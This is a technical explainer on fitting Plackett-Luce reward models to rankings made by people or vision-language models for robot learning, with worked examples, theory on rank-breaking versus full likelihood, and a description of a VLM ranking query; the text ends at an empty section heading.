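# Plackett-Luce reward models trained on rankings from vision-language models

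## Learning a robot's reward from rankings, made by people or by AI

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a score to an observation or a stretch of a robot's behaviour, and the robot's learning algorithm tries to maximize that score. Researchers can train a reward model on rankings. A judge ranks several things the robot has done from best to worst, and the network learns to score them in the same order. The standard statistical model of such rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on down to the last. Roboticists adopted it to describe how people rank. In newer work the judge is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, and it is an open question whether Plackett-Luce also describes how VLMs rank.

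### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a state from its environment at each time step and chooses an action according to its policy, the rule that maps states to actions. The environment returns a reward, and the agent learns to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Somebody has to supply the reward, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) argues that writing it by hand goes badly because many goals are hard to state formally and learning algorithms tend to exploit an approximate reward in ways its designer never intended.

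For example, *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with a hand-written navigation reward for a wheeled robot. The reward adds up four penalties, for distance to the goal, heading error, closeness to obstacles and abrupt changes of action, with weights of 1/5, 1, 1/8 and 1 that the team chose empirically. It has no term for crosswalks or for how much room pedestrians like to have. The obstacle term also needs LiDAR, a laser range-finder that has trouble with glass. In a hallway with glass walls, both policies that the team trained on this reward failed in every trial.

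Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) met a similar problem with robot hands in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*. A hand with more than twenty joints can complete a task in many ways, and reinforcement learning often settles on an ugly one, with fingers twisted around each other after a throw. The team tried penalising torque and energy use, on the theory that people move economically, but average success across four tasks fell from 0.71 to 0.45. Success at opening a bottle cap fell from 0.63 to zero.

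People can often see which of two attempts at a task looks better, even if they couldn't write a correct reward function for it. Preference-based reinforcement learning therefore fits a reward model to comparisons of the agent's own behaviour and uses that model to train the agent.

### Once round the training loop

Katkuri and colleagues use a plain version of the loop, with a VLM as the judge. After a warm-up, each iteration runs as follows.

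1. The robot acts. It follows its current policy from a fresh start and produces one trajectory, of at most 500 time steps.
2. The program stores every transition (state, action, next state), together with the camera image, in the replay buffer, a store of past experience.
3. The program draws K images at random from the buffer and asks the judge to order them by progress on the task. It does this M times. K is the ranking size and M the number of rankings per iteration.
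4. The reward model trains on all the rankings collected so far, old and new.
5. The updated reward model recomputes the reward of the transitions in the buffer.
6. The policy trains against those rewards, and the next iteration starts.

The fifth step, relabelling, matters because the policy-learning algorithm here, soft actor-critic, is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from transitions that earlier policies produced. This makes good use of scarce robot time, but an older reward model assigned the rewards stored with those transitions. Without relabelling, the policy would train on a mixture of outdated and current rewards for the same behaviour.

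The judge sees very little of what the robot does. A buffer of 100,000 images contains about five billion possible pairs, and far more groups of three or four, so M limits how many the judge ranks, and the reward model has to generalise from those. Before any querying, the robot explores for a while without the judge, under an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without this warm-up, the first images would all come from roughly one trajectory and look much alike. Katkuri and colleagues concede that such unguided exploration fits poorly with their aim of training physical robots, because it could be dangerous.

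Labelling errors can compound because the policy determines which images enter the buffer. A reward model that has learned something false steers the policy towards the wrong behaviour, so later queries contain more of it.

The judge can compare segments or single images, called frames. A segment is a run of consecutive states and actions, and its score is the sum of the rewards of its steps. A frame shows how far open a drawer is, which is enough if the task is only to open the drawer. It doesn't show how the arm moved, so it would be useless for judging whether a hand moves naturally. The usual formulas score segments, but the VLM in the loop above is given single frames.

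The other choice is how many items the judge compares at once. In pairwise feedback, the judge picks the better of two items. The usual statistical model for this is Bradley-Terry, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two items' scores. In listwise feedback, the judge ranks three or more items, and Plackett-Luce extends Bradley-Terry to these rankings. A ranking of five items implies ten pairwise judgments, and a ranking of 25 implies 300.

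### HALO: a listwise reward on a real robot

Katkuri and colleagues cite HALO as an early case of Plackett-Luce-style reward learning in vision-based robotics. HALO teaches a mobile robot to steer using an ordinary colour camera. It learns offline from recordings, so the robot does not act during training and the loop above has only two steps, labelling and fitting.

Most of the frames come from a public dataset in which a person drives a wheeled or legged robot around a university campus. Seneviratne and colleagues annotated 25 of its 139 scenes, about 107,000 frames. The campus drivers nearly always did well, and the reward model needed examples of things going wrong, so the team added 116 scenes of their own, about 33,000 frames. They cut around 100 of the added scenes short at a point where driving on would have led to a collision or another unsafe outcome.

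For each frame, the annotator answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down, or speed up, and whether it was in immediate danger or behaving poorly. As long as the answers stayed the same, the annotator could advance through the frames without entering them again.

So nobody ordered a list. A formula produced the rankings, starting from the action that the human driver took, or from a corrective action (usually slower, with a sharp turn) where the annotator had flagged danger. Around this reference action (v\*, ω\*) the program lays a grid of five forward speeds v and five turning rates ω, which makes 25 candidates, and scores each by its distance from the reference:

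P(v, ω) ∝ exp(−|v − v\*| / τ_v) · exp(−|ω − ω\*| / τ_ω)

The annotator's answers set the two temperatures, τ_v and τ_ω. If the annotator indicated a direction, the temperature is low enough to put at least 95% of the probability on that side. If the annotator had no preference, the temperature is high, which makes the scores nearly flat. All 25 scores in a frame are also multiplied by the same factor, which is larger in scenes with more safe options and negative in scenes flagged as dangerous. The program then sorts the candidates by score but always puts the reference action first.

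The reward model trains on these rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss and three additional terms. The first, with a weight of 2.0, pushes the gap between two actions' rewards to be proportional to the distance between the actions. The second, weighted 0.05, pulls the predicted rewards towards the raw scores and penalizes large errors more. The third, weighted 0.01, keeps rewards small. The first two terms add information about magnitudes that a ranking does not contain, so it is hard to tell how much of HALO's performance comes from the listwise loss.

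Seneviratne and colleagues tested the learned reward on a Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled robot, running ten trials of each method in each of three places. They used the reward to train policies with two offline algorithms, IQL and TD3-BC, and as a cost term in a classical planner, the dynamic window approach (DWA). VANP is a competing navigation method that, like HALO, relies on vision.

| Method | Uses LiDAR | Outdoor crosswalk | Low light | Glass-walled hallway |
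|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO reward, IQL policy | No | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Hand-written reward, IQL policy | Yes | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| HALO reward, TD3-BC policy | No | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Hand-written reward, TD3-BC policy | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HALO reward in the DWA planner | No | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| DWA planner alone | Yes | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| VANP | No | 60% | 60% | no figure |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison because they share a learning algorithm and differ in the reward. The policy trained on HALO's reward succeeded nine times in low light and eight times in the hallway, against one and zero for the policy trained on the hand-written reward. Differences this large are unlikely to be luck, even with ten trials. The IQL policy trained on HALO's reward also stayed closer to the path a human driver took. Its greatest deviation at the crosswalk, measured as a Fréchet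 distance, was 1.1 metres, against 3.7 metres with the hand-written reward. The evidence is much weaker for the team's headline figure, an improvement of at least 33.3% in success rate over earlier vision-based methods. That figure matches the increase from VANP's 60% to HALO's 80% at the crosswalk, a difference of two trials.

HALO's learned reward doesn't account for where the robot is going, so the team used it to replace the obstacle penalty and kept the hand-written terms for goal distance and heading. One saved version of the model would do well outdoors, while another was better around people indoors. The robot also sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of the camera's view.

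The results are good evidence that a reward learned from rankings can beat a hand-written one on a real robot. The main gap in the evidence for Plackett-Luce is that no baseline fits the same rankings pair by pair, so the results don't show whether the listwise likelihood contributed.

### People who ranked, and people who compared pairs

HALO's rankings are computed from a formula, so they also provide little evidence about how well Plackett-Luce describes a human judge. Studies in which people sorted lists themselves provide better evidence.

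Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, asked participants to rank six trajectories at a time. They wanted to learn from people who disagree, or who have different goals on different occasions, and to recover each goal separately from data that isn't labeled by goal. Pairwise comparisons can fail because two different mixtures of goals may produce the same pattern of pairwise choices. Earlier theory guarantees that a mixture of up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! Plackett-Luce models can be recovered from rankings of K items, and six is the smallest K for which this guarantee covers a mixture of two goals.

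Myers and colleagues ran two studies. In one, 24 people ranked flights of a simulated lunar lander. For each query, they were told the goal was either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, but the learning algorithm was not given the goal. In the other, 26 people working in pairs ranked video clips of a real Fetch robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The researchers then tested how well the fitted model predicted ten further rankings by the same people. In the lander study, nine or ten carefully chosen queries did as well as fifteen random ones. In the banana study, choosing queries carefully reduced the number needed by only about 10%. The rankings contained usable information about what people wanted, but no robot policy was trained on them.

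Five years later, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, cut the list to three to stay within the limits of working memory. Their 14 participants taught a robot arm how to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot gestures for happiness, sadness and anger. The study compared ways of choosing which behaviours to show. One method samples around the current best guess, so its candidates tend to look alike. The team's own method starts from the same samples but spreads the candidates apart. Participants rated the spread-out lists easier to use, at 5.50 against 4.87 on a scale from 0 to 8. The difference is modest and the group of students was small, but the result is what one would expect, because similar items are hard to rank and people make more mistakes on them.

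Neither study tests the Plackett-Luce assumption. Both teams had to simulate users to measure accuracy against a known truth. They drew the simulated answers from the same family of choice models that their algorithms assume, so the tests show that the methods work if people choose that way.

The hand study by Ding and colleagues gives the most information about the work of labelling. It also uses pairwise comparisons, although its appendix introduces Plackett-Luce as the general case. Five labellers watched two videos of simulated hands side by side and chose the more human-like one, or answered "Not Sure". Each answer took 10 to 20 seconds, and the team collected 1,000 per round over four rounds. A program cut each trajectory into overlapping windows of eight time steps, about a third of a second each, which turned 1,000 answers into 100,000 to 200,000 training samples. These samples are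 far from independent, since all the windows from a trajectory get the same label. The team then added the learned reward to the ordinary task reward and retrained the policies.

After the fourth round, the labellers preferred the retrained policies in 35.7% of 500 trials and the original ones in 13.4%. The split after the first round was 25.1% to 22.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the later rounds. On four tasks left out of the reward model's training, the split was 24.9% to 13.0%. The same five people supplied the training labels and the final verdicts, so it is hard to know whether anyone else would agree. The hands' average success on the 17 training tasks fell from 0.55 to 0.47, but it barely changed on the four other tasks.

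In the remaining trials, about half, the labellers answered "Not Sure". They had only two videos to compare and were told to state a preference only when they saw a clear difference. A complete ranking doesn't allow "Not Sure" as an answer, so if the team had asked for full orderings of five videos, many of the positions would have been guesses.

These four studies are an incomplete human reference point for AI-made rankings. None covers the full process, in which people rank lists, a Plackett-Luce reward model learns from those lists, and a policy then trains on that reward.

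### Why the labelling moved to VLMs, and why it stayed pairwise

At 10 to 20 seconds per answer, the 4,000 labels in the hand study amount to between 11 and 22 hours of watching videos for one reward model. The loop also needs its labels a few at a time during training, so a person would have to be available whenever an iteration ended. In Katkuri and colleagues' experiment on simulated manipulation tasks, that person would have had to answer four questions after each of 182 trajectories in every training run. A VLM can answer at any hour and, unlike a person, does not tire.

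Early attempts used a model such as CLIP to compute the similarity between an image and a text description of the goal, and used that similarity as the reward, without any comparisons. This gives the model little context. RL-VLM-F (2024) returned to preferences, using a VLM to pick which of two images was closer to the goal. Later work gave the VLM more input, such as the path the robot had taken, but still had it compare only two items at a time.

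Katkuri and colleagues trace the use of pairwise comparisons to human labellers, who find it hard to produce a full ranking when the differences are subtle. The field therefore settled on pairs and the Bradley-Terry model, and the builders of VLM systems inherited both. Katkuri and colleagues argue that the trade-off has since changed, because a VLM can order several images in one request and theory suggests that full rankings use data more efficiently than the pairs they can be split into.

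Only some of the old reasons for preferring pairs no longer apply, however. With a VLM, fatigue is no longer a problem, and a longer list costs little extra. But some differences between images are still subtle, and longer lists of randomly drawn images are more likely to contain a near-tie. We would need to measure whether a VLM handles near-ties better than Ding's labellers did.

A deeper worry concerns the labeller that Plackett-Luce assumes, which Dennler and colleagues call "noisily rational". The model assumes that every item has a true score and that, at each step of a ranking, the labeller is most likely to pick the remaining item with the highest score. The chance of error shrinks as the gap between that score and the others grows. Mistakes therefore mostly involve items with similar scores, where they do the least damage, and they average out over enough rankings. This is a plausible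 rough description of an attentive person, though the robotics studies took it for granted.

A VLM may also favour an image because of its place in the prompt, which is known as position bias. Or it may misread the same kind of image every time, a systematic error that more labels would not correct. If such errors are common, the fitted scores will reproduce them, and the robot will learn behaviour that scores well because of them. Katkuri and colleagues believe they are the first to train a Plackett-Luce reward on VLM rankings, and they say little work has explored whether the benefits found with human preferences carry over to VLMs.

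## The Plackett-Luce likelihood and how a reward is fitted to it

The Plackett-Luce model makes assumptions about how a judge chooses, and whether it suits a VLM depends on them. They are easiest to see if we build the model up from a single choice.

### From one choice to a whole ranking

Suppose a judge looks at a set S of images and tries to pick the one that shows the most progress. The judge isn't perfectly consistent, so it picks each image i with some probability P(i | S). In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of picking one item over another do not depend on which other items are present. This is now known as Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, if a judge picks image A twice as often as image B when it sees only those two, it also picks A twice as often as B from a set of five that includes both.

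The axiom leaves very little freedom. Take any item as a reference, and let w_i be the odds of picking item i over the reference. These odds are the same in every set, and the probabilities within a set must add up to one, so (as long as none of them is zero)

P(i | S) = w_i / Σ_{j in S} w_j

The weights are positive, so we can write each as w_i = exp(s_i) and call s_i the item's score. The formula then becomes the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities.

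A ranking requires a second assumption: the judge makes every successive pick by this same rule, and earlier picks affect later ones only by removing items. As Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, point out, Luce's axiom and this sequential procedure are together equivalent to Plackett-Luce. Write s_(1) for the score of the item in first place, s_(2) for the second, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive picks gives the likelihood of a ranking of K items:

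P(ranking) = Π_{k=1..K} exp(s_(k)) / [exp(s_(k)) + exp(s_(k+1)) + … + exp(s_(K))]

The last factor is always 1 because only one item remains. In reward learning, an image's score is the reward network's output for that image.

With K = 2 there is only one real choice, and the likelihood becomes

P(1 above 2) = exp(s_1) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s_1 − s_2))]

which is the Bradley-Terry model.

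For example, if images A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The judge picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665, and then picks B over C with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The correct order ABC therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The order BAC has probability 0.216, ACB has 0.179, and the reversed order CBA has 0.024.

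The axiom is doubtful when a set contains near-duplicates. Suppose a judge prefers frame A, which shows a half-open drawer, to frame B two times out of three. Now add a frame A′ that looks almost exactly like A. The axiom keeps the odds between A and B fixed, so A, A′ and B have weights of 2, 2 and 1, and B's chance of coming first falls from 1/3 to 1/5. But a judge who can't tell A from A′ may be choosing only between a half-open drawer and whatever B shows, in which case B would still come first about a third of the time. A replay buffer contains many near-duplicates, such as the frames in which the arm hasn't yet touched the drawer.

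### The same model as scores plus noise

*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) describes an equivalent model that makes the source of randomness explicit. Each item has a true score s_i. The judge perceives U_i = s_i + ε_i, where ε_i is a random error, and sorts the items by U_i. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the rankings follow Plackett-Luce exactly. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with cumulative distribution function exp(−exp(−c)) and a standard deviation of about 1.28.

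Treating the ranking as a race shows why the two descriptions agree. If U_i has Gumbel noise, then X_i = exp(−U_i) is an exponentially distributed waiting time with rate exp(s_i), and the item with the highest U has the shortest wait. When the waiting times are independent, each item finishes first with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the softmax again. Exponential waiting times are also memoryless, so once the first item has finished, the others' remaining waits have the same distributions as at the start. The probability that each remaining item finishes second is therefore a softmax over those items, as in the sequential description.

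Other noise distributions give other ranking models, which Hajek and colleagues group as Thurstone models. Gumbel noise is convenient because it gives the simple formula above for the probability of a ranking, whereas normally distributed noise would require a numerical integral.

In the Plackett-Luce model, the error on each item's score is random, independent of the errors on the other items, and equally large on average for every item. A systematic error instead acts like a change in the true score, so fitting the model can't separate it from a real difference in progress.

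### What rankings can and can't determine

Adding the same constant to every score multiplies all the numerators and denominators by the same factor, which cancels, so rankings determine only the differences between scores. Statisticians usually fix the constant by requiring the scores to sum to zero. A reward network normally has no such constraint, so its zero point is arbitrary. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because the constant then adds the same total to every policy's return. If an episode can end early, a positive constant rewards the robot for prolonging it and a negative one rewards the robot for ending it quickly, regardless of what the robot achieves.

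The size of a difference in reward is meaningful only relative to the judge's noise. The judge orders a pair correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4. Two judges with the same opinions would therefore produce rewards on different scales if one were more consistent than the other. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that dividing all the scores by a temperature allows for this, but they set the temperature to 1.

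If a perfectly consistent judge puts A first in every ranking that contains it, the likelihood keeps rising as A's score rises, so no finite score maximizes it. Hajek and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting all scores to a fixed range. Without such a limit, the gaps between a network's rewards will partly depend on how long it was trained. Katkuri and colleagues cite a related result by Xu and Kankanhalli that when preferences are nearly deterministic, small changes in some comparisons can cause disproportionate changes in others. This happens under both Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, although Plackett-Luce is provably less sensitive. It could matter for a VLM that gives the same answer whenever it is shown the same images.

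### The loss and its gradient

To fit the reward model, we look for network weights that make the judge's actual rankings as probable as possible. In practice, the training program minimises the negative log-likelihood, which turns the product of choices into a sum:

L = Σ_{k=1..K−1} { log[exp(s_(k)) + … + exp(s_(K))] − s_(k) }

The program sums or averages L over all the rankings. For the order ABC in the example, the first choice contributes −log 0.665 = 0.408 and the second −log 0.731 = 0.313, for a total loss of 0.721. The unlikely order CBA would have a loss of 3.721. A network that gives every image the same score has a loss of log(K!), which is 1.79 for three images and 4.79 for five, so raw losses from rankings of different sizes aren't comparable.

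The derivative of the loss with respect to one item's score is simple. At every stage where the item is still available, take the softmax probability that the judge picks it, and subtract 1 if the judge did pick it:

∂L/∂s_i = Σ_{stages k with i still available} [p_k(i) − 1{i picked at stage k}]

For the order ABC, the calculation runs as follows.

| Item | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
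| A | 0.665 − 1 = −0.335 | already picked | −0.335 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.731 − 1 = −0.269 | −0.024 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.359 |

Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative, so A's score goes up, C's goes down, and B's barely moves. The derivatives add up to zero because the likelihood depends only on differences between scores. They also shrink as the predictions improve, so a ranking has almost no effect on training once the scores make the judge's order nearly certain.

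The program doesn't adjust the scores directly, of course, because they are outputs of a network. It passes all K images through the same network, computes the derivatives above, and uses the chain rule to find the gradient for the weights ψ:

∇_ψ L = Σ_i (∂L/∂s_i) · ∇_ψ r_ψ(image i)

A change that raises the score of image A will usually raise the scores of similar images too, including images the judge never ranked.

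The loss is convex in the scores, so it has no local minima above the global minimum where gradient descent could get stuck. It is also convex in the weights if the score is a linear function of fixed features, but not if the score comes from a neural network.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Rank-breaking is an easier way to use a ranking. It splits a ranking of K items into its K(K−1)/2 implied pairs and fits those with the Bradley-Terry loss, as though the judge had compared each pair separately. Zhu and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model tuned on human feedback, in this way. The rankings came from people who ranked several of the model's answers.

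The order ABC implies that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. With the example scores, the three pairwise losses are 0.313, 0.313 and 0.127, which add up to 0.753. The table compares the two losses for all six possible orders.

| Order | Probability | Full loss | Summed pair loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.486 | 0.721 | 0.753 |
| BAC | 0.216 | 1.535 | 1.753 |
| ACB | 0.179 | 1.721 | 1.753 |
| CAB | 0.066 | 2.721 | 3.753 |
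| BCA | 0.029 | 3.535 | 3.753 |
| CBA | 0.024 | 3.721 | 4.753 |

The two losses are on different scales, so the lower total for the full loss doesn't mean that it fits better. The pair loss treats the three comparisons as independent, so they can come out in a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With these scores, the pair model gives such circles a combined probability of 13%, although no ranking can contain one.

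Rank-breaking still works because Plackett-Luce is internally consistent, meaning that adding C to the list doesn't change the probability that A ranks above B. The probabilities of the orders with A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB) add up to 0.731, which is what Bradley-Terry predicts for A against B alone. Each pair taken from a ranking is therefore a valid Bradley-Terry comparison, and the pair loss's only flaw is that it ignores how pairs from the same list depend on each other. Han and Xu prove that, if the rankings follow Plackett-Luce, the true scores minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the pair model and the true distribution.

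At the minimum of the pair loss, each item's average predicted rank equals its average observed rank. In the example, the scores predict average ranks of 1.39 for A, 2.00 for B and 2.61 for C. The ranking ABC puts them at 1, 2 and 3, and the derivatives of the pair loss are the observed ranks minus the predicted ones, −0.39, 0 and 0.39. Matching average ranks also explains why BAC and ACB have the same pair loss in the table. Each swaps two neighbouring items with a score gap of 1, and the pair loss does not depend on whether the swap is at the top or the bottom. The full likelihood distinguishes the two because it models first place as a choice among three items and second place as a choice between the remaining two.

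One could also keep only pairs that have no item in common, which Hajek and colleagues call independence-preserving breaking. From a ranking of four images A, B, C and D, the program might keep A against B and C against D. It has to pair the images without regard to where the judge placed them, for example at random, because pairing first place with third would fix the winner in advance. If the rankings follow Plackett-Luce, these pairs are independent Bradley-Terry comparisons. But the method keeps only two of the six pairs in a list of four, and only one of the three in a list of three.

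### How much the full likelihood gains

Both methods recover the right scores if the judge follows Plackett-Luce, so the choice between them depends on how many rankings each needs. Zhu and colleagues study a simple version of the problem, in which a state comes from a fixed distribution and a labeller ranks K actions in that state. The true reward is a linear function θ·φ of known features φ, so only the d numbers in θ have to be learned. They add that the items in a list could also come from different states, as the images in a robot's buffer do. They prove that with n rankings, the error of both estimators shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), apart from constants and a term for the confidence level. They measure the error in a norm weighted by the data, so a mistake counts more when more comparisons bear on it.

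For a finite number of rankings, Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full likelihood contains a factor of K² that their bound for rank-breaking lacks, which makes the full likelihood look worse. They think the factor comes from a loose proof, which seems right because the comparison reverses as the number of rankings grows. In the limit, if the model is correct, maximum likelihood has the smallest variance a well-behaved estimator can have. Rank-breaking has a larger variance because its pair loss isn't the true likelihood of the rankings. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with lists of four and nine items, between 10 and 500 rankings, and three-dimensional features and parameters drawn at random. Both estimators converged, and the full likelihood had the smaller error, with a wider gap for nine items than for four.

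These results don't tell us whether the gain is large enough to matter at the ranking sizes that people use with robots. When all the items have equal true scores and each has its own parameter, we can calculate it exactly. Write H_K for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The Cramér-Rao calculation by Hajek and colleagues, which gives the smallest possible variance of an unbiased estimator, implies a variance per ranking proportional to (K − 1)/(K − H_K) for the full likelihood. The general formula from Zhu and colleagues gives (4/3)(K + 1)/K for rank-breaking, on the same scale. The ratio of the two is the extra cost of splitting the rankings:

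| Ranking size K | Variance of rank-breaking relative to the full likelihood |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 1.14 |
| very large | approaches 1.33 |

With lists of three to five items, splitting the rankings requires only about 4% to 9% more of them to reach the same precision. In the worked example, unequal scores make little difference. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the excess variance is under 1% for the gap between A and B and about 9% for the gap between B and C. An advantage this small would be very hard to detect in a robot policy's success rate, which varies a great deal between training runs. This is consistent with the results of Katkuri and colleagues, who compared the two losses on VLM rankings of the same size and found no difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

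Hajek and colleagues look at the worst case instead. In their setting, m people each rank some of n items, with k items per person on average, and each item has its own unknown score. They prove that the average squared error per item can't go to zero unless the total number of item placements, mk, grows at least in proportion to n. This holds even for an oracle that sees the noisy values U_i and not just their order. They then show that if people receive random sets of items, a total that grows like n log n is enough, both for the full likelihood and for splitting rankings into all pairs. Both methods are therefore minimax-optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no method can have a much better worst case. This is consistent with the finding that the full likelihood has a smaller variance, because that advantage is only a constant factor, which results of this kind ignore.

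Their simulations used 1,024 items and between 16 and 128 complete rankings, which they cut into shorter lists. With enough rankings, the error of maximum likelihood came close to the theoretical minimum. Splitting the rankings into pairs with no items in common raised the squared error by a factor of about four when all the scores were equal, and about six when they ranged from −2 to 2. For equal scores, keeping all the pairs would have raised it by only about a third. So nearly all the added error comes from discarding pairs rather than from using a pairwise loss.

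There is also some evidence against the full likelihood. According to Katkuri and colleagues, Lee, Yi and Oh found that a rank-breaking method was faster to compute and performed better in practice than the Plackett-Luce method on the same rankings, although their theory also covered the benefits of longer lists. The speed difference is unlikely to matter for a reward network, because evaluating the softmax over five scores takes almost no time compared with passing five images through the network. Error bars can require much more computation. According to Han and Xu, the exact variance of the full estimator requires a sum over every possible order of a list, and they gave up on computing it for horse races with 14 runners, which have about 87 billion possible orders.

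### Neural networks, and judges who break the rules

Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and known, while a network that scores images usually has to learn its features from the rankings. In an appendix, they consider nonlinear rewards and derive an error bound for pairwise comparisons. This bound has an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward function curves and doesn't shrink as the data grow. They leave finding a bound that goes to zero as an open problem. They also show that, with unlimited data, the true parameters minimise the rank-broken loss even for a nonlinear reward. This doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find those parameters, or that a realistic number of rankings will bring the network close to them.

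Hajek and colleagues give each item its own score, so their theory requires every item to appear in some comparisons. If no chain of rankings connects two groups of items, nothing determines their relative scores. In the experiment by Katkuri and colleagues, the 728 rankings of a training run cover at most 3,640 different images, even with five per ranking, which is less than 4% of a full buffer. These rankings could not determine a separate score for every image, and the method is workable only because the network gives similar images similar scores. Its success therefore depends heavily on how well the network generalises, which neither loss controls and none of these variance formulas describes.

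The theorems also assume that the items are chosen in advance, but in the robot's training loop the choice depends on the policy, which depends on earlier rankings.

The other assumption is that the judge follows Plackett-Luce. Without it, the argument for the full likelihood is much weaker, because maximum likelihood is efficient only when the model is correct. A judge might instead work from the bottom, removing the worst image first, then the worst of the rest. If it follows Luce's axiom for these rejections, picking image i as the worst with probability proportional to exp(−s_i), the resulting distribution over rankings differs from Plackett-Luce. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for images A, B and C, the probability of the order BAC falls from 0.216 to 0.179, and that of ACB rises from 0.179 to 0.216.

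For this judge, every pair still follows Bradley-Terry exactly, with the same scores, so rank-breaking recovers 2, 1 and 0. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood converges to about 1.89, 0.90 and 0, however many rankings it is fitted to. The error is small and leaves the order intact, so the example isn't a reason to avoid Plackett-Luce. But it shows that the full likelihood relies on an assumption about whole lists, while rank-breaking needs only the pairs within each list to follow Bradley-Terry. If the pairs don't follow it either, both methods converge to scores that fit only approximately. These scores generally differ between the methods, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

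### A good fit can still give a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues show that a policy trained on the estimated reward can be bad even when the judge follows the model, the reward is linear, and the estimator converges. Their example has four actions and two unknown numbers, θ₁ and θ₂.

| Action | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | θ₁ + θ₂ | −0.9 |
| a₂ | θ₁ | −1.0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0.0 |
| a₄ | θ₂ | 0.1 |

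The true values are θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 0.1, so a₄ is the best action. All but one of the n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, whose rewards differ only by θ₂, so with enough data the estimate of θ₂ becomes very accurate. The remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, provides the only information about θ₁. The labeller wrongly prefers a₂ with probability about 27%. When that happens, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ₁ is positive, and the policy picks a₁ or a₂, which are worse than a₄ by at least 1.

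The expected loss from following the learned reward stays above 0.1 however many comparisons of the same kind are added. The weighted measure of fit still improves as n grows, because only one of the n comparisons bears on θ₁ and the measure gives the error in θ₁ correspondingly little weight. Zhu and colleagues confirmed both effects in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. The failure doesn't depend on using pairs, since pairwise comparison is the special case K = 2.

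Zhu and colleagues propose making the policy pessimistic. The algorithm calculates the worst value each policy could have under any parameter values reasonably consistent with the data, not just the best estimate, and picks the policy whose worst case is best. In the example, this penalises a₁ and a₂ for relying on the poorly known θ₁, and the loss then goes to zero as n grows. The exact method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, but they list several practical approximations, including implicit Q-learning (IQL). The more successful of HALO's two learned policies used IQL, although HALO's experiments don't show whether pessimism was the reason.

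HALO learns from a fixed set of recordings, much like the setting of the theorem. A robot that keeps collecting data has another way to correct the problem. If its reward model overrates an unfamiliar situation, the policy will steer towards it, images of it will enter the buffer, and the judge may then rank them low. This works only if the judge is shown those images and ranks them correctly. Katkuri and colleagues' loop has no penalty for uncertainty in the estimated reward, and it selects images for queries at random, without prioritising those whose estimated reward is most uncertain.

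## How a vision-language model produces a ranking, and how consistent it is

In the Plackett-Luce model, a judge's mistakes are random and mostly involve items that are nearly equal. Whether a VLM's mistakes follow this pattern depends on the VLM and the task.

### One query from start to finish

In the drawer task that Katkuri and colleagues used, with a ranking size of four, the program draws four different frames at random from the replay buffer. The frames can come from any point in an attempt, and from the same attempt or different ones. Each is a 300-by-300-pixel image from a camera that the team positioned to show the drawer clearly. The simulator makes the robot arm transparent so that it doesn't block the view, which wouldn't be possible with a physical robot.

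The program sends all four frames to the VLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, in one request, along with the goal and an instruction to order the images from best to worst. The prompt also includes the sentence "You must choose a complete best-to-worst ranking even if differences are subtle." The team set the model's reasoning effort to "none", so it answers without working through the comparison first.

The program discards any answer that isn't a valid ranking, such as one that omits a frame or lists one twice. It checks only the form of the answer, so a ranking that mistakenly puts a closed drawer first will pass if it includes every frame once. Katkuri and colleagues don't report how many rankings failed the check or how many of the valid ones were correct.

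The goal in the prompt includes criteria for comparing the images. For the drawer, the model should prefer the image in which the drawer is visibly farther open. For closing a door, it should judge the angle of the door, not the position of the gripper. For pressing a button, it should rank the images by how much of the button's grey shaft is still showing. If two shafts look equally long, the image with the robot's fingertips closer to the button wins. The button prompt is almost a reward function in words, since it includes a quantity to measure and a tie-breaker. People still do part of the reward design, although describing a shaft is much easier than writing a program to measure one.

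### Whether the judge can answer "unsure"

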